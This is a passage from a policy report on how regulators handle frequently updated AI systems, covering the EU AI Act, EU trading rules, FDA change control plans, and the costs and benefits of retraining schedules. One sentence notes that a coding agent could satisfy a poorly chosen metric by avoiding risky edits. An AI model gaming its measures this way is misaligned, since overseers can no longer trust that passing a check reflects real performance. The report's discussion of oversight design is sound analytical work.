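| It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Different people get through, although the code and training data are the same |
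| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Accuracy may change significantly |

Whether each of these is substantial depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated, so a provider has a reason to describe future changes broadly. However, CERRE notes that changes must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so a plan that allowed any update that raises the reward should not be enough. A more useful plan for the hiring agent might allow weekly retraining on the same kind of data, but let a new version go live only if it shortlists qualified men and women at rates within three percentage points of each other.

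A rollback is also a change to the system, so the provider can avoid doubt by listing it in the plan, along with the versions that staff may restore.

Assessing each system separately can miss problems that arise between systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second program uses the first one's estimate to set its alarm threshold. A planned update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm program was tested with the old estimates and may now perform worse. Patients may therefore be less safe even though neither provider has made a substantial modification.

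### Live tests on real people

The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such tests for high-risk systems under certain conditions, including that the tester must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

This condition suits a short canary release better than a long A/B test. If the hiring agent wrongly rejects an applicant, the retailer can reconsider her only while the job is open, so it would have to check the rejections before filling each post. But to learn whether the agent picks better employees, the retailer has to hire some of the people it recommends and see how they do, and those decisions are hard to reverse.

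CERRE finds it unclear how the exemption applies to common practices such as A/B tests of an updated system among existing users. Counting every such test as real-world testing or as a release would place a heavy burden on companies with frequent updates, while counting none would let them avoid the Act's protections by calling live use a test.

### Trading within preset limits

The EU's trading rules are an older model of staged release. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, whether or not the algorithms learn. The UK has kept the same rules, which appear in its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook.

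The regulation follows an algorithm from testing to shutdown:

1. The firm tests the algorithm in an environment separate from the one it trades in. The tests must show, among other things, that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and still works when markets are under stress.
2. A person chosen by senior management authorises the release. The same applies to every substantial update.
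3. Before release, the firm sets limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of trading venues it uses.
4. The firm records every material change, including who made it and who approved it.
5. In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at once. The regulation calls this kill functionality.

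The preset limits resemble those of a canary release. Under the regulation's preamble, firms should set cautious limits and monitor the algorithm more closely even if it has already worked well on another venue. But the article on limits doesn't specify when a firm may raise them or require a comparison with the previous version, so a firm could comply without learning whether the new version is better.

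The kill function cancels waiting orders but not completed trades. The firm must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader or client responsible. With a learning agent, it would make sense to record the version too, because the firm could not tell from the algorithm's name alone which update caused a fault.

A limit on each order isn't enough if an algorithm can repeat orders. Suppose a client wants to buy 10,000 shares and the algorithm splits the purchase into orders of 500. If it gets stuck in a loop and sends 1,000 of these, every order is within a limit of 500, but the firm has bought 500,000 shares. A similar fault did serious damage to Knight Capital in one morning. In a non-binding briefing for national supervisors, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) therefore expects firms to check the running total against the client's original order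 and to set hard limits that traders cannot override themselves.

The regulation doesn't mention AI, so the briefing explains how supervisors should apply it to systems that learn. Firms must test again after a material change, and ESMA says they should consider doing so when they retrain a machine-learning component, among other changes. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It doesn't say how many that takes, so a firm would need a fixed reference version, as Lonkar proposes.

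### Approving future changes to medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. A change to an approved device could require a new application, which is a poor fit for software that improves every few months. In December 2022, Congress added a section on predetermined change control plans to federal law. If the FDA authorises such a plan with the original application, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again.

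The FDA's non-binding guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for changing AI software include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

Suppose a company sells software that finds possible tumours on lung scans and wants to retrain it every three months on scans from more hospitals. Its plan could look like this:

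| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retraining on new lung scans, with the same patients and purpose |
| Methods | On fresh scans, the new version must find at least 94% of tumours overall and 90% at each hospital, with no more false alarms than before; otherwise the old version stays |
| Impact | Scans from one hospital's new machine could make the software worse elsewhere, so the company tests each hospital separately |

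If the company later wanted the software to find broken ribs, the plan would not cover that change, because an authorised plan applies only to the changes it specifies.

The EU has a similar exception for planned changes. The FDA reviews the plan before sale, but the EU's definition of a substantial modification refers to an assessment carried out by the provider. Unless the law requires an outside body, the company itself may therefore judge whether its plan is good enough.

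### An agent with five versions a day

National Law Review's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance* explains that the FDA's guidance covers changes that software makes automatically. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) adds that a change control plan should state how often updates will happen and set guardrails for automatic ones. The guidance includes devices that update continuously, so frequent updates are possible in principle, but the regulator approves the procedure for making new versions rather than each version.

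This works well if the agent can change only a small part of the system. Suppose a heart monitor learns when to sound its alarm, and can set the threshold to any whole number from 90 to 110 beats a minute. Engineers can test all 21 settings in advance. The monitor could then change its setting every hour and still use only tested ones. Many of the live systems described earlier, such as Alibaba's stock agent, have similar limits.

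A language model has far too many weights to test every combination. The plan has to limit the model's behaviour instead, which means testing each version. At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, requiring 2,000 fresh test cases per version would use up 9,600 cases a day. The results may also come too late. If doctors need two weeks to confirm a diagnosis, a company at that pace would release about 67 versions before it knew how the first one had performed.

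The plan would also need the right measures. If a plan had set a minimum only for the share of edits that users keep, every version of Cursor's agent that avoided risky edits could have passed.

A company could let the agent adjust a few tested settings many times a day and hold new weights, tools and instructions for a weekly or monthly release with full tests. The agent would learn more slowly than Cursor's, which may be acceptable for a medical device but harder to justify for a program that suggests code to a programmer who reads it.

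### Do the rules freeze useful learning?

The case for binding rules is strongest when an agent can harm people outside the company that runs it. A company has its own reasons to test whether an agent loses money, but fewer reasons to look for wrongly rejected applicants, who may never find out why they were rejected. Competition also discourages testing, because a company that tests for a month releases later than a rival that tests for a day. A minimum testing requirement for all companies reduces that disadvantage. Rules can also require a company to decide in advance who may stop a system, which is hard to settle during an emergency.

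The main objection is that assessments can leave outdated systems in use. Suppose a bank's lending agent decides 10,000 applications a week, and its error rate is 5% just after retraining and rises by 0.2 percentage points each week as conditions change. With weekly retraining, the error rate averages 5.1%. If the bank retrains only every 26 weeks because of the cost of assessments, the average rises to 7.6%, or 250 more wrong decisions a week.

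Weekly retraining without an assessment risks letting a bad update through. If one update adds ten percentage points to the error rate and the bank takes ten weeks to notice, it causes 10,000 extra wrong decisions, as many as the slower schedule causes in 40 weeks. Assessments that stop such updates therefore reduce total errors if a bad update would otherwise occur more than once every 40 weeks. The right schedule for a business depends on how often its updates go wrong and how quickly it notices.

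Planned changes make the conflict less severe, because the bank can keep retraining within tested limits. Even when the EU requires a new assessment, it can reuse some earlier tests. CERRE cites the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This helps less with a language model, because retraining can change almost any part of its behaviour.

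Evidence that the rules reduce harm is thin. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so they have no record yet. The trading rules have been in use for years. ESMA and national supervisors reviewed one part of them in 2024, after a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. They found that most firms had the required checks on orders before trading, but that firms set up and managed these checks in different ways, which were "not always robust". This suggests binding rules can get most firms to install a safeguard without ensuring that it works well. The review examined compliance, so it can't show how many faulty orders the checks stopped or how many crashes would have happened without them.

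For medical devices, researchers could compare recalls and injuries between devices with and without authorised plans. They would have to allow for differences between manufacturers, since a company that can write a convincing plan may also test its software more carefully. The AI Act will eventually produce some data too, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and breaches of fundamental rights. To calculate a rate from those reports, researchers would also need to know how many systems are in use and how often each one changes.
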